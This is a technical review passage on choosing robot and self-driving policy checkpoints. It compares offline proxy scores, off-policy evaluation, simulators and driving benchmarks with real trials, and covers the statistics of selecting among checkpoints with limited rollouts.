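|---|---|---|
| Raw error | −0.61 | 42.5 |
| Raw error, decisive segments only | −0.78 | 25.8 |
| Full score without the segments | −0.69 | 35.4 |
| Full score without smoothing | −0.80 | 0 |
| Full score without timing alignment | −0.85 | 0 |
| Full score | −0.87 | 0 |

Marking the decisive segments helps most. The marks don't need to be exact; shifting a segment by less than 40% of its length made little difference. Dividing the error by the size of the movement didn't fix the reversed order for data amounts, which suggests that small movements in those segments aren't the only reason marking them helps.

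Huang and colleagues compared four policies at a time on real robots, with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar surroundings. When the same people recorded the training and held-out data, the rank correlation was −1.00 in three comparisons and −0.40 in the fourth. When different people recorded the held-out data, it was −1.00, −0.60, −0.40 and +0.40. In the worst case, unplugging a charger in new surroundings, the policy with the best offline score was the worst of the four. Under the researchers' rating system, which works like chess ratings, the best policy would be expected to score about 89% against the worst.

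Even the perfect correlations warrant some caution. Ranking four policies at random would produce a perfect correlation 1 time in 24, and these policies differed in how much data they had trained on.

### Making a shortlist of checkpoints

An offline score can be useful even if it doesn't rank the best checkpoint first. If the best one is usually in the top five of 12, a laboratory can test those five and skip the rest. Top-$k$ accuracy measures this as the share of training runs in which the checkpoint with the highest success rate is among the $k$ best-scoring ones.

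Kim and colleagues measured it on their eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and ten held-out demonstrations for scoring. The ideal correlation is again +1, and normalised regret is a share of the gap between the best and worst checkpoints.

| Score | Rank correlation | Best checkpoint first | In top 3 | In top 5 | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 75% | 95% | 0.08 |
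| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 25% | 54% | 72% | 0.15 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 59% | 75% | 0.24 |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | 0% | 8% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0 | 8% | 25% | 42% | – |

RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in fewer than half of the runs, so it isn't reliable enough to be the only basis for the final choice. It did very well at producing a shortlist. Testing only its top five checkpoints would remove 58% of the rollouts and miss the best checkpoint in about one run in 20. The laboratory would then have to decide how to divide its trials among those five.

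The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Rank correlation, validation loss | Rank correlation, RACE | Normalised regret, validation loss | Normalised regret, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Cleanup | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Can Sort | −0.89 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Coffee | −0.40 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Drawer Cleanup | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Lift Tray | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
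| Pouring | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Threading | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Three Piece Assembly | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Validation loss worked well on six of the eight tasks, where its average normalised regret was 0.04, slightly better than RACE's 0.07. It failed badly on Can Sort and Coffee, while RACE had a positive correlation on every task. RACE's main advantage here is that it avoids very bad choices, which matters because nobody knows in advance which tasks validation loss will fail on.

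The failure on Can Sort may also be less serious than it looks. The mean maximum rank violation, which accounts for the size of ranking mistakes, was only 0.07 for validation loss on that task. For a violation this small when the order was almost completely reversed, the checkpoints probably differed by only about ten percentage points. Averaged over all eight tasks, the measure was 0.030 for RACE and 0.042 for validation loss, a much smaller difference than the correlations suggest.

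In the 1,800 rollouts that Kim and colleagues ran on a real arm, RACE's ranking agreed with success for π0.5 and also for Diffusion Policy, where validation loss and action error had tended to reverse the order. The off-manifold norm correlated moderately with success for Diffusion Policy, but mostly because it separated the early checkpoints from the rest. It could barely distinguish the later checkpoints, which a laboratory would be choosing between. Each checkpoint had 30 rollouts, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, and it is uncertain which checkpoint is truly best.

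RACE's score also tracked harm in the lid test, falling by 1.4% with the harmless noise and by 52.7% with the damaging noise. The off-manifold norm worsened by 2.5% and 2.0% respectively, so it did not show that one version was ten times as harmful. The test covered one policy on one task, but it isolates the dilution problem better than a correlation can.

### Tuning and reference runs

RACE's best results depend on settings chosen separately for each task, such as the number of similar observations and the percentile that sets the tolerance. Kim and colleagues measured how much this tuning helps, averaging over the eight tasks and three kinds of reference runs:

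| Settings | Rank correlation | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for each task | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Shared, except for the number of similar observations | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Shared by all tasks | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The headline correlation of 0.83 comes from tuned settings. A laboratory with a new task has no success rates to tune against until it runs some rollouts, so 0.69 is more realistic to expect. That is still better than the off-manifold norm, which averages 0.48 over the same three kinds of reference runs, and validation loss, which averages about zero.

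The tolerances contribute more than the running product does. In a separate test on four tasks, the full method had a correlation of 0.76. Replacing the running product with a simple average lowered it to 0.63. Using one fixed tolerance for all situations lowered it to 0.42, and setting every tolerance to the largest difference among similar reference actions lowered it to 0.31.

The references don't have to be human demonstrations. When Kim and colleagues used successful rollouts of another trained policy, RACE's correlation was 0.79, and when they added noise to that policy's actions, it was 0.78. The correlation for validation loss fell from 0.52 to −0.10 without the added noise and to −0.47 with it. The comparison without added noise may contain an error, because the detailed results list identical RACE figures for Can Sort and Drawer Cleanup.

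Successful runs can still take a lot of work to collect. On the real robot, Kim and colleagues trained on 20 demonstrations of each task and held out 30 for scoring. A laboratory with 50 demonstrations might get a better policy by training on more of them, even if it then had to choose a checkpoint less carefully. Kim and colleagues didn't test this trade-off.

### Recovery, new approaches and intended uses

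When the evaluator computes these scores only on recorded observations, they can't show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes. RACE gives less weight to what follows a large error, but it can't identify which of those errors the policy would have recovered from.

Like ordinary action error, the scores can also penalise a good solution that the demonstrators never used. RACE sets a tight tolerance wherever the reference runs agree, even if another route would work, and Critical Interval MSE has the same problem inside a marked segment. An arm that never starts moving could also score well. As a next step, Cowling suggests limiting action error to the approach and the grasp, but the scored frames would then exclude the idle period at the start, where that failure occurs.

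Pan and colleagues present the off-manifold norm as a way to study why training methods differ, not as a rule for choosing checkpoints. Huang and colleagues recommend Critical Interval MSE for quickly comparing similar models during development, but they say it can't replace robot trials and is less suitable for long tasks that require planning or memory.

Kim and colleagues recommend RACE for tracking progress during training and choosing which checkpoints to test on the robot. They note that it ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates. A checkpoint that scores 0.8 doesn't necessarily succeed 80% of the time, and if every checkpoint in a run is bad, RACE will still rank one of them first.

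## Value estimates, simulators and driving scores in place of real trials

The scores in the previous section compare a policy's actions with an expert's, so they can't show whether an unusual action would have worked. Other proxies estimate what happens after the policy acts. They use logs of earlier attempts and their outcomes, simulators or, in self-driving research, traffic rules applied to a planned path.

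### Estimating success from logged attempts

Off-policy evaluation uses logged runs of one policy to estimate how well a different policy would do. The log must contain the observations and actions from each run and a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to logged runs that resemble the new policy's behaviour:

1. At each step, divide the probability that the new policy gives to the logged action by the probability that the old policy gave it.
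2. Multiply these ratios over the whole run to get the run's weight.
3. Multiply each run's reward by its weight, and average over all $N$ runs.

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_t^{(i)}\mid o_t^{(i)})}{\mu(a_t^{(i)}\mid o_t^{(i)})}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ is the old one.

The estimate is correct on average, but it can vary widely. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random for ten steps, and the new policy has one fixed choice at each step. On average, one logged run in 1,024 will match the new policy throughout. A matching run gets a weight of 1,024, and every other run gets zero. With 1,000 logged runs, there is a 38% chance that none match and the estimate is zero, however good the new policy is. For a 20-step task, about one run in a million would match.

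Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that this variance grows exponentially with the length of the task. Capping the weights reduces the variance but biases the estimate, and someone has to choose the cap. Human demonstrations add another difficulty because nobody knows how likely the operator was to choose each action.

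Fitted Q evaluation avoids these probabilities by training a network, $Q$, to predict the total future reward after an action:

1. For each logged step, take the observation $o$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next observation $o'$.
2. Compute the action that the new policy would take at $o'$.
3. Train the network so that $Q(o,a)$ moves towards $r + \gamma\,Q(o',\pi(o'))$, where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less.
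4. Repeat many times, then average the predictions for the new policy's first action over the logged starting positions.

Fitted Q evaluation can combine parts of different runs. Suppose that in one logged run a robot approaches a ball slowly, grips it loosely and drops it. In another, it approaches quickly, grips the ball tightly and succeeds. Both runs pass through the same position above the ball. A new policy that approaches slowly and grips tightly matches neither run, so importance weighting estimates its value as zero. Fitted Q evaluation learns from the first run that a slow approach leads to that position, and from the second that a tight grip from there succeeds, so it predicts success.

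The prediction is unreliable if the new policy takes actions that aren't in the log, because the network has to extrapolate. A log of only successful demonstrations is even less useful. If $\gamma$ is 1 and every run ends with a reward of 1, a network that always predicts 1 fits the data perfectly and gives every checkpoint the same score. A robotics laboratory would therefore need to keep records of its failed attempts as well as its demonstrations.

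### Choosing an estimator without trials

Fitted Q evaluation has hyperparameters of its own, such as network size and training time. The usual way to check these settings would be to run policies and compare the estimates with the results. Zhang and Jiang call this a chicken-and-egg situation, because the estimator is supposed to make those runs unnecessary.

An early large test was nevertheless encouraging. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies for each of several simulated tasks, including moving objects with a robot arm and steering a humanoid from camera images. The policies differed in training method, network size, learning rate and training length. The eight training lengths ranged from 50,000 to 225,000 steps, so part of the problem resembled choosing a checkpoint. The researchers ran each policy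 100 times to measure its actual performance.

The rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning and a related method that favours the more rewarding actions in the data. The best of the five policies with the highest estimates was often almost as good as the best policy overall. Both methods keep a policy close to the logged actions, where there is data to support the estimates.

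The estimates were much worse for D4PG, which trains the policy to choose whatever action the value network rates most highly, so the policy can exploit the network's mistakes. On some humanoid tasks, the value network from D4PG's own training gave its worst policies the highest ratings. Training a new network with fitted Q evaluation reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. Paine and colleagues used one default set of hyperparameters for the evaluator and describe how to choose them as an open problem.

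Zhang and Jiang test the value networks that many training methods already produce. Their method compares the networks in pairs, grouping the logged steps to which both assign similar values. It then checks whether each network's value matches the average reward plus the value it predicts for the next step. On Atari games, this sometimes needed only a twentieth as much data as fitted Q evaluation. It worked less well for continuous actions, where the value networks from training are often poor. For those tasks, Zhang and Jiang run fitted Q evaluation with several settings and use their method to choose between the results.

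#### Selection can be as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, first posted in 2023, prove that picking the better of two policies is, in the worst case, no easier than estimating how good each one is. Suppose a method could reliably pick the better of two policies from a log. It could then be used to compare a policy whose success rate is unknown with an artificial option that always gives a reward of 0.5. If the method picks the policy, the next artificial option gives 0.75, and if not, 0.25. Seven such choices narrow the success rate to a range of less than one percentage point. If the method needed little data to pick the better policy, it could therefore also estimate a policy's success rate from little data, which earlier proofs show is impossible in the worst case.

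In the worst case, the number of logged runs needed is on the order of $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$, where $A$ is the number of possible actions, $H$ the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error. For two actions and 30 steps, $A^{H-1}$ alone is about 540 million. Much less data can be enough if the log covers the situations and actions that every candidate policy would produce and the network can represent their values. Selection can also be easy when evaluation is hard, for example when all the candidates are equally good and any choice will do.

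Liu and colleagues also tested selection on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, with policies saved at intervals from 50,000 to a million training steps. Neither fitted Q evaluation nor their own method consistently did better than picking at random. Their method picks the policy with the smallest Bellman error, which is the gap between a predicted value and the reward plus the predicted value of the next step. Among the early Breakout policies, it tended to choose the least trained, because their networks predicted small values and so had small errors. Selecting for low validation loss can also favour undertrained diffusion policies, though for a different reason.

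On simpler control tasks, using fitted Q evaluation to shortlist ten policies and the Bellman error to pick one of them worked consistently well, and better than using either method alone.

The results of Paine and colleagues are encouraging for a laboratory that trains by imitation, because behaviour cloning gave some of the most reliable estimates. But their logs contained rewards, and all the policies ran in simulation. The Atari results show that even a standard dataset can lack the coverage needed for selection.

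### Choosing without a reward

Imitation data often contain no rewards. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained over 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks to see which other measures could replace rewards. They used behaviour cloning and two methods in which the agent also practises in the simulator. To simulate a practitioner's choice, they drew 25 of 100 hyperparameter settings at random, picked one using a proxy measure and looked up the reward it earned. They repeated this 100 times.

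The best proxy was the Wasserstein distance between the states that the policy visited and those in the demonstrations. This is roughly how far, on average, one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into the other. Choosing both the training method and its settings this way gave rewards similar to the demonstrator's when averaged over each group of tasks.

Action error did worse, though it sometimes still selected policies that earned at least 75% of the demonstrator's reward. It also tended to favour behaviour cloning even where another training method worked better, probably because behaviour cloning directly minimises action error.

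The Wasserstein measure requires running the policy to collect states to compare with the demonstrations, so it isn't an offline proxy. On a real robot, it would save the work of judging each outcome, but the trials would still have to be run. It should detect an arm that never leaves its resting position, since the demonstrations cover the whole movement. It could miss a dropped ball if the recorded states include the arm's joints but not the ball. The experiments used complete numerical descriptions of the state, so a robot that relies on cameras would first need a way to turn images into comparable numbers.

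Hussenot and colleagues found little difference between measuring against the training demonstrations and against held-out ones, and they suggest that training on all the demonstrations may be better. This advice is useful for the state comparison, but action error on training data can be misleading, as Cowling showed by comparing models trained on different amounts of data.

Another option is to reuse settings that worked on a different task with a known reward, but this was less reliable than comparing states. With an adversarial imitation method, the settings that worked best on a hopping robot reached 119% of the demonstrator's reward on that task but only 8% on opening a door.

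### Running the policy in a simulator

In a simulator, the policy's actions affect what it observes next, so simulated trials can show compounding errors and attempts to recover. The results apply to the real robot only if the simulator represents the important parts of the real setting well.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* tests how well a policy's performance in SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two real robots, predicts its performance on those robots. The researchers ran the same policies in both settings and compared the results using Pearson's correlation and the mean maximum rank violation. They also report that changes in the surroundings affected the policies similarly in simulation and on the robots.

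A simulator can do well on both measures and still give the wrong success rates. If every policy succeeds 20 percentage points more often in simulation than in reality, the simulator still ranks them perfectly. That is enough for choosing a checkpoint, but not for deciding whether the chosen one is reliable enough to use.

Simulators are especially useful for policies that are dangerous to run on a real robot, but their accuracy is hardest to check for these policies because there are few real results to compare against. In the SIMPLER study, for example, operators stopped testing one policy on the drawer tasks after two real trials because they thought it could damage the robot.

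#### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A few real trials can correct the simulator's success rate if the laboratory runs the same scenes in both settings. Let $F$ be the simulated result and $R$ the real one, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat J = \bar F_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar R_{\text{paired}} - \bar F_{\text{paired}}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages. Suppose a policy succeeds in 700 of 1,000 simulated scenes. The laboratory picks 20 of these scenes at random and recreates them on the robot. The policy succeeds in 16 of the 20 in simulation and 12 on the robot. The corrected success rate is 70% + (60% − 80%), or 50%. It is lower than the 60% from the real trials because the 20 scenes were easier than average in the simulator.

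Whether this helps depends on how often the simulator's result matches the robot's in individual scenes. If the robot failed in four scenes where the simulation succeeded and the results otherwise agreed, the standard error is about nine points, compared with 11 for the real trials alone. If the totals were the same but only the simulation succeeded in seven scenes and only the robot in three, the standard error rises to 15 points, so the laboratory would do better to ignore the simulator.

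#### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces the hand-built simulator with a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. The policy chooses its next action from the predicted images, and the network uses that action to predict the images that follow. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's video generator Veo as the world model.

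World models are appealing for safety testing because a collision in a generated video damages nothing. However, a model that has seen few accidents may predict their consequences badly. For example, it might generate a convincing video of a glass surviving a squeeze that would break it. A video's realism is therefore weak evidence that the model can identify a dangerous policy. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists the validation of world models as an open problem in self-driving research. To test whether a world model can identify dangerous policies, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the real outcomes of harmful actions, perhaps using cheap objects and low forces.

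### Scores for self-driving

Self-driving researchers have large stores of recorded traffic, so they have long relied on open-loop scores. The traditional one is displacement error, the distance between the path a model plans and the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that this error had no meaningful correlation with driving quality in simulation. Li and colleagues later showed that a small network could match the best displacement errors on a popular dataset, nuScenes, using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic.

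The choice of recordings helps explain that result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *iPad*, a study of a driving model with that name, that about three quarters of nuScenes scenes involve simple straight driving. On Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark with more difficult traffic, a similar network that ignores the camera images completed no routes successfully.

#### A score based on driving rules

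NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores a planned path by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the human driver's path. The model sees a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along that path, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$\text{Score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

Its five components run from 0 to 1:

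- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and 0.5 for a collision with a static object.
- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area.
- **TTC (time to collision)** is 0 if the car comes within one second of a collision, assuming constant speed and direction.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover.
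- **C (comfort)** is 0 if the car brakes, accelerates or turns too sharply.

These hypothetical plans show how the components combine:

| Plan | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives normally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Creeps forward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Stays parked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Makes full progress but follows too closely | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
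| Cuts a corner across the pavement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A parked car gets more than half of the maximum driving score because it breaks no safety rule. The score penalises inactivity only moderately, though more than action error penalises a robot arm for waiting to move.

#### Comparing the score with simulated driving

Wang and colleagues checked NAVSIM against published results from Bench2Drive, where the model drives 220 short routes and other vehicles react to it. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves the score. Of the 15 driving models they considered, eight had complete results on both benchmarks.

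| Open-loop measure | Models | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Full NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 |
| Displacement error (ideal is −1) | 7 | −0.36 |

The displacement result comes from a slightly different set of models under stricter driving rules. It isn't statistically significant (p = 0.43), and the seven pairs of values Wang and colleagues list actually give a correlation of −0.14. By either figure, displacement error was little help in ranking these models.

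The full NAVSIM score did much better, but eight models are too few for a precise comparison. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1 for the full score and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision component. All eight models had collision scores between 97.8% and 99.5%, which left little variation to compare. The model with the highest NAVSIM score completed 60% of the Bench2Drive routes successfully, compared with 70% for the best model.

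The largest disagreement was over SafeDrive, which led on all three safety components but came fifth in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful because they also say that the rules used for these results score slow driving separately and allow more time. SafeDrive could still have got stuck waiting for a gap in traffic.

Recorded traffic can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding collisions. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle keeps moving as it did in the recording. In a reactive simulation, its driver might brake or swerve and cause a collision.

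Answering questions about traffic scenes is another open-loop test. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) gives such questions to 15 vision-language models, which process both images and text, and then has them drive in simulation. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 scored higher than the 2-billion-parameter version on the questions (43.5 versus 39.3) but lower on driving (0.7 versus 1.2). Both drove so badly that the difference in their driving scores may mean little, since another model of similar size, MiniCPM-V 4.5, scored 5.4.

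#### Checkpoints of one driving model

Guo and colleagues directly studied how to choose between checkpoints, which is a different problem from comparing published models. They randomly chose 20 checkpoints, saved after the tenth epoch, from two versions of iPad, scored each one with rules like NAVSIM's, and then had it drive on Bench2Drive.

The full open-loop score and its progress component correlated positively with driving performance in simulation, but the collision and time-to-collision components correlated negatively. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest predicted collisions would therefore have tended to yield one that drove worse in simulation. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because simulated traffic can respond to the car and recorded traffic can't. Comfort also correlated negatively, perhaps because many Bench2Drive scenes require sudden braking.

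The checkpoints came from two versions of the model, so differences between the versions could account for some of these correlations. The result still shows why a component needs checking before it is used to select a model, even if its name sounds reassuring. Collisions measured in replayed traffic, for example, may be a poor guide to safe driving when other road users react.

#### Larger models of one design

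The most regular relationship between open-loop and closed-loop results comes from the self-driving company Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models of the same basic design, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. As training compute increased, the loss fell smoothly, and so did the number of failures when models from this series drove in 30-second simulated scenes.

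A failure meant a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The fitted curve for the number of failures $\eta$ was

$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{b} + K$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $b$ is negative and $K$ is the number of failures that remains however large $C$ becomes. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies found weaker relationships because they compared models that differed in several ways at once.

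However, the amount of computation could explain the agreement, just as the amount of training data did in Cowling's study. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar trend as training data increases, with simulated driving performance levelling off at about 20,000 scenes for behaviour cloning. To find out whether loss helps to choose a checkpoint, researchers would have to compare models trained with the same amount of data and computation.

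The Waymo result also depended on closed-loop testing at an earlier stage. Each model generated 128 paths, and a setting controlled how much weight the system gave to progress when choosing among them. The researchers adjusted this setting for each model in simulation until all the models drove with about the same assertiveness. A developer with only recorded data could not have made this adjustment, and without it, differences in driving style could have hidden the trend.

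## Choosing with a limited number of trials

The success rate used to judge every proxy in the earlier sections is itself an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. A laboratory that keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint may be choosing one that scored well by chance, and this risk grows with the number of checkpoints it tests.

### How precise a success rate is

The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

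$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 7 successes in 10, this gives 0.645 ± 0.248, or 40% to 89%. For 35 in 50, also a 70% success rate, it gives 0.686 ± 0.123, or 56% to 81%. Five times as many rollouts only halve the width of the interval. The formula also works at the extremes. For 10 successes in 10, it gives 72% to 100%, whereas the simpler "plus or minus two standard errors" would give 100% with no uncertainty.

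The calculation assumes that rollouts are independent and that each starts from a newly drawn condition. Many robot tests repeat a few conditions instead. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Because each policy's 25 rollouts covered only five arrangements, a Wilson interval based on $n = 25$ would be too narrow for predicting success from new ones.

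Comparing two policies takes far more rollouts than most laboratories run. To tell success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

At the usual 5% significance level, where $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, a test wrongly reports a difference between equal policies 5% of the time. At 80% power, where $z_\beta = 0.84$, it detects a real difference 80% of the time. For policies that succeed 70% and 80% of the time, $n$ is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 rollouts of each. At *RoboDojo*'s pace, the 580 rollouts would take one robot nearly 11 hours. Distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 80 rollouts of each, because $n$ is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

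Picking the better of two checkpoints, however, takes fewer trials than proving that it is better. With 50 rollouts of each, someone who keeps the higher scorer and tosses a coin for ties will choose an 80% policy over a 70% one about 88% of the time, and will give up 1.2 percentage points of success on average. A laboratory that only has to pick a checkpoint can accept that risk, but it is too high for a published claim that one checkpoint is better than the other.

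Comparing the two intervals by eye is also unreliable. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute points out that intervals can overlap even when a direct test would separate the policies. For example, 30 and 40 successes in 50 trials have overlapping intervals of 46–72% and 67–89%, yet a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. The team ran 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition, more than is usual, and still warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Its intervals describe individual checkpoints and leave out the variation between training runs, so they can support keeping one checkpoint over another but not a general claim about the method that produced it.

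### The best of many scores is too high

Suppose a training run saves 40 checkpoints that all truly succeed 70% of the time, and a laboratory tests each one 50 times, as in robomimic's longer runs. Any single checkpoint has a 1.8% chance of succeeding 42 times or more. If the results are independent, the chance that all 40 fall short of 42 is

$$(1 - 0.018)^{40} \approx 0.48$$

The top score therefore has a slightly better than even chance of being at least 42 out of 50, or 84%, and averages about 83%. The laboratory would announce a gain of 13 or 14 points over a typical checkpoint when there is no gain. An ordinary Wilson interval doesn't protect against this, since for 42 out of 50 it runs from 71% to 92% and excludes the true rate.

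If every checkpoint faces the same 50 starting scenes, or if neighbouring checkpoints behave alike, their scores are not independent. They tend to rise and fall together, so the best score is less inflated. The bias is also smaller when one checkpoint really is much better than the rest, because it would probably score highest even without luck.

Averaging several top scores reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example above, the average of the five highest scores would still be about 80%. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that earlier studies often report either the highest periodic score or an average of several peaks, and it reports the highest on one benchmark. *SOAR* (2026), which introduces a fast way of generating robot actions, follows earlier work in averaging the five best evaluations from each run. To check the comparison, its researchers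 also ran only the final checkpoints on new episodes. Their method still had a higher average than its rival in all five groups of tasks, so selection alone doesn't explain its lead.

Fresh trials remove the bias because they were not used to choose the winner. A lucky streak in the earlier trials has no effect on the new ones, so the average of the new trials is an unbiased estimate of the winner's success rate. The laboratory has to report the new trials by themselves, because including the old ones would bring back part of the bias.

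In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) selected a checkpoint using one set of layouts and then tested it on another. The task was for a simulated arm to put an aubergine in a basket. Jia had compressed a robot policy called Octo, found that the smaller version failed, and retrained it. The selected checkpoint succeeded in 24 of 36 trials on the selection layouts but in only 18 of 36 on the held-out layouts, which Jia ran after fixing the choice. Luck is only one possible reason for the drop. The selection layouts also appeared in the retraining data, and the original policy did slightly worse on the held-out layouts too, with 17 successes compared with 19.

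### How many checkpoints to try

A laboratory can use its trials to test many checkpoints briefly or a few thoroughly. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) study a related choice in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*. They argue that the best training method for offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from stored data with rewards, depends on how many policies a practitioner can run. They call this number the online evaluation budget.

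A comparison on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, tested behaviour cloning against CQL, a reinforcement learning method that lowers its value estimates for actions outside its data. With only one randomly chosen policy to run, the average reward was 1,794 for behaviour cloning and 1,773 for CQL, practically a tie. With three policies to try, behaviour cloning led by 2,179 to 2,072. But CQL reached 2,391 with eight tries and 2,832 with 30, while behaviour cloning had only three settings to choose from and stayed at 2,179. A paper that reported only the best result would show CQL far ahead, which is little help to someone who can run only two policies.

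The calculation behind these figures gives the expected best result from $b$ random picks. With the true success rates sorted from lowest to highest, $J_{(1)}$ to $J_{(N)}$, it is

$$\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right]$$

Checkpoints A to E in the first section had success rates of 10%, 40%, 50%, 85% and 45%. One random pick gives 46% on average, the better of two gives 59%, and the best of three gives 65%. The formula allows the same checkpoint to be picked more than once. With two different checkpoints, the average is 62%. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded 50% of the time, so running two random checkpoints and keeping the better one would have done better on average than choosing by validation loss.

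Random choice is therefore a serious baseline for any offline score. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared it with fitted Q evaluation, Bellman error and action error on simulated industrial control, energy management and share trading. No measure was best in every setting, and the ranking changed with the number of trials. Random choice was often competitive when few trials were allowed, and in some settings it was the best. Action error did reasonably well on the industrial and energy tasks. A new offline score should beat random choice at the number of trials the laboratory can run.

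Two assumptions limit the argument's use on robots. The first is that running a policy reveals its true value, but ten rollouts leave a wide interval around the estimate. The second is that only the best policy found matters. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov warn that this assumption is poorly suited to risky settings, because one of the randomly picked policies might cause an accident. They also discuss a more flexible approach, active offline policy selection (Konyushkova et al., 2021), which uses the result of each run to decide which policy to run next.

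### Stopping a comparison early

Checking the results as they come in, and stopping once one checkpoint is clearly ahead, makes an ordinary significance test more likely to find a difference that isn't there. If two checkpoints perform equally well and someone applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner rises to about 19%.

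A sequential test allows for the repeated looks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduce one called STEP for comparing two policies by success and failure. It works as follows:

1. Before the first trial, the evaluator fixes the tolerated error rate, such as 5%, and the largest number of trials per policy, $N_{\max}$.
2. A program works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each number of trials. It spreads the tolerated error evenly, so that after $n$ trials the chance of having wrongly declared a winner is at most $n/N_{\max}$ of the total, whatever success rate the two equal policies share.
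3. The evaluator runs each policy once, looks up the two success counts, and either stops or runs another pair.
4. If the trials run out first, the result is "undecided", which doesn't mean that the policies are equal.

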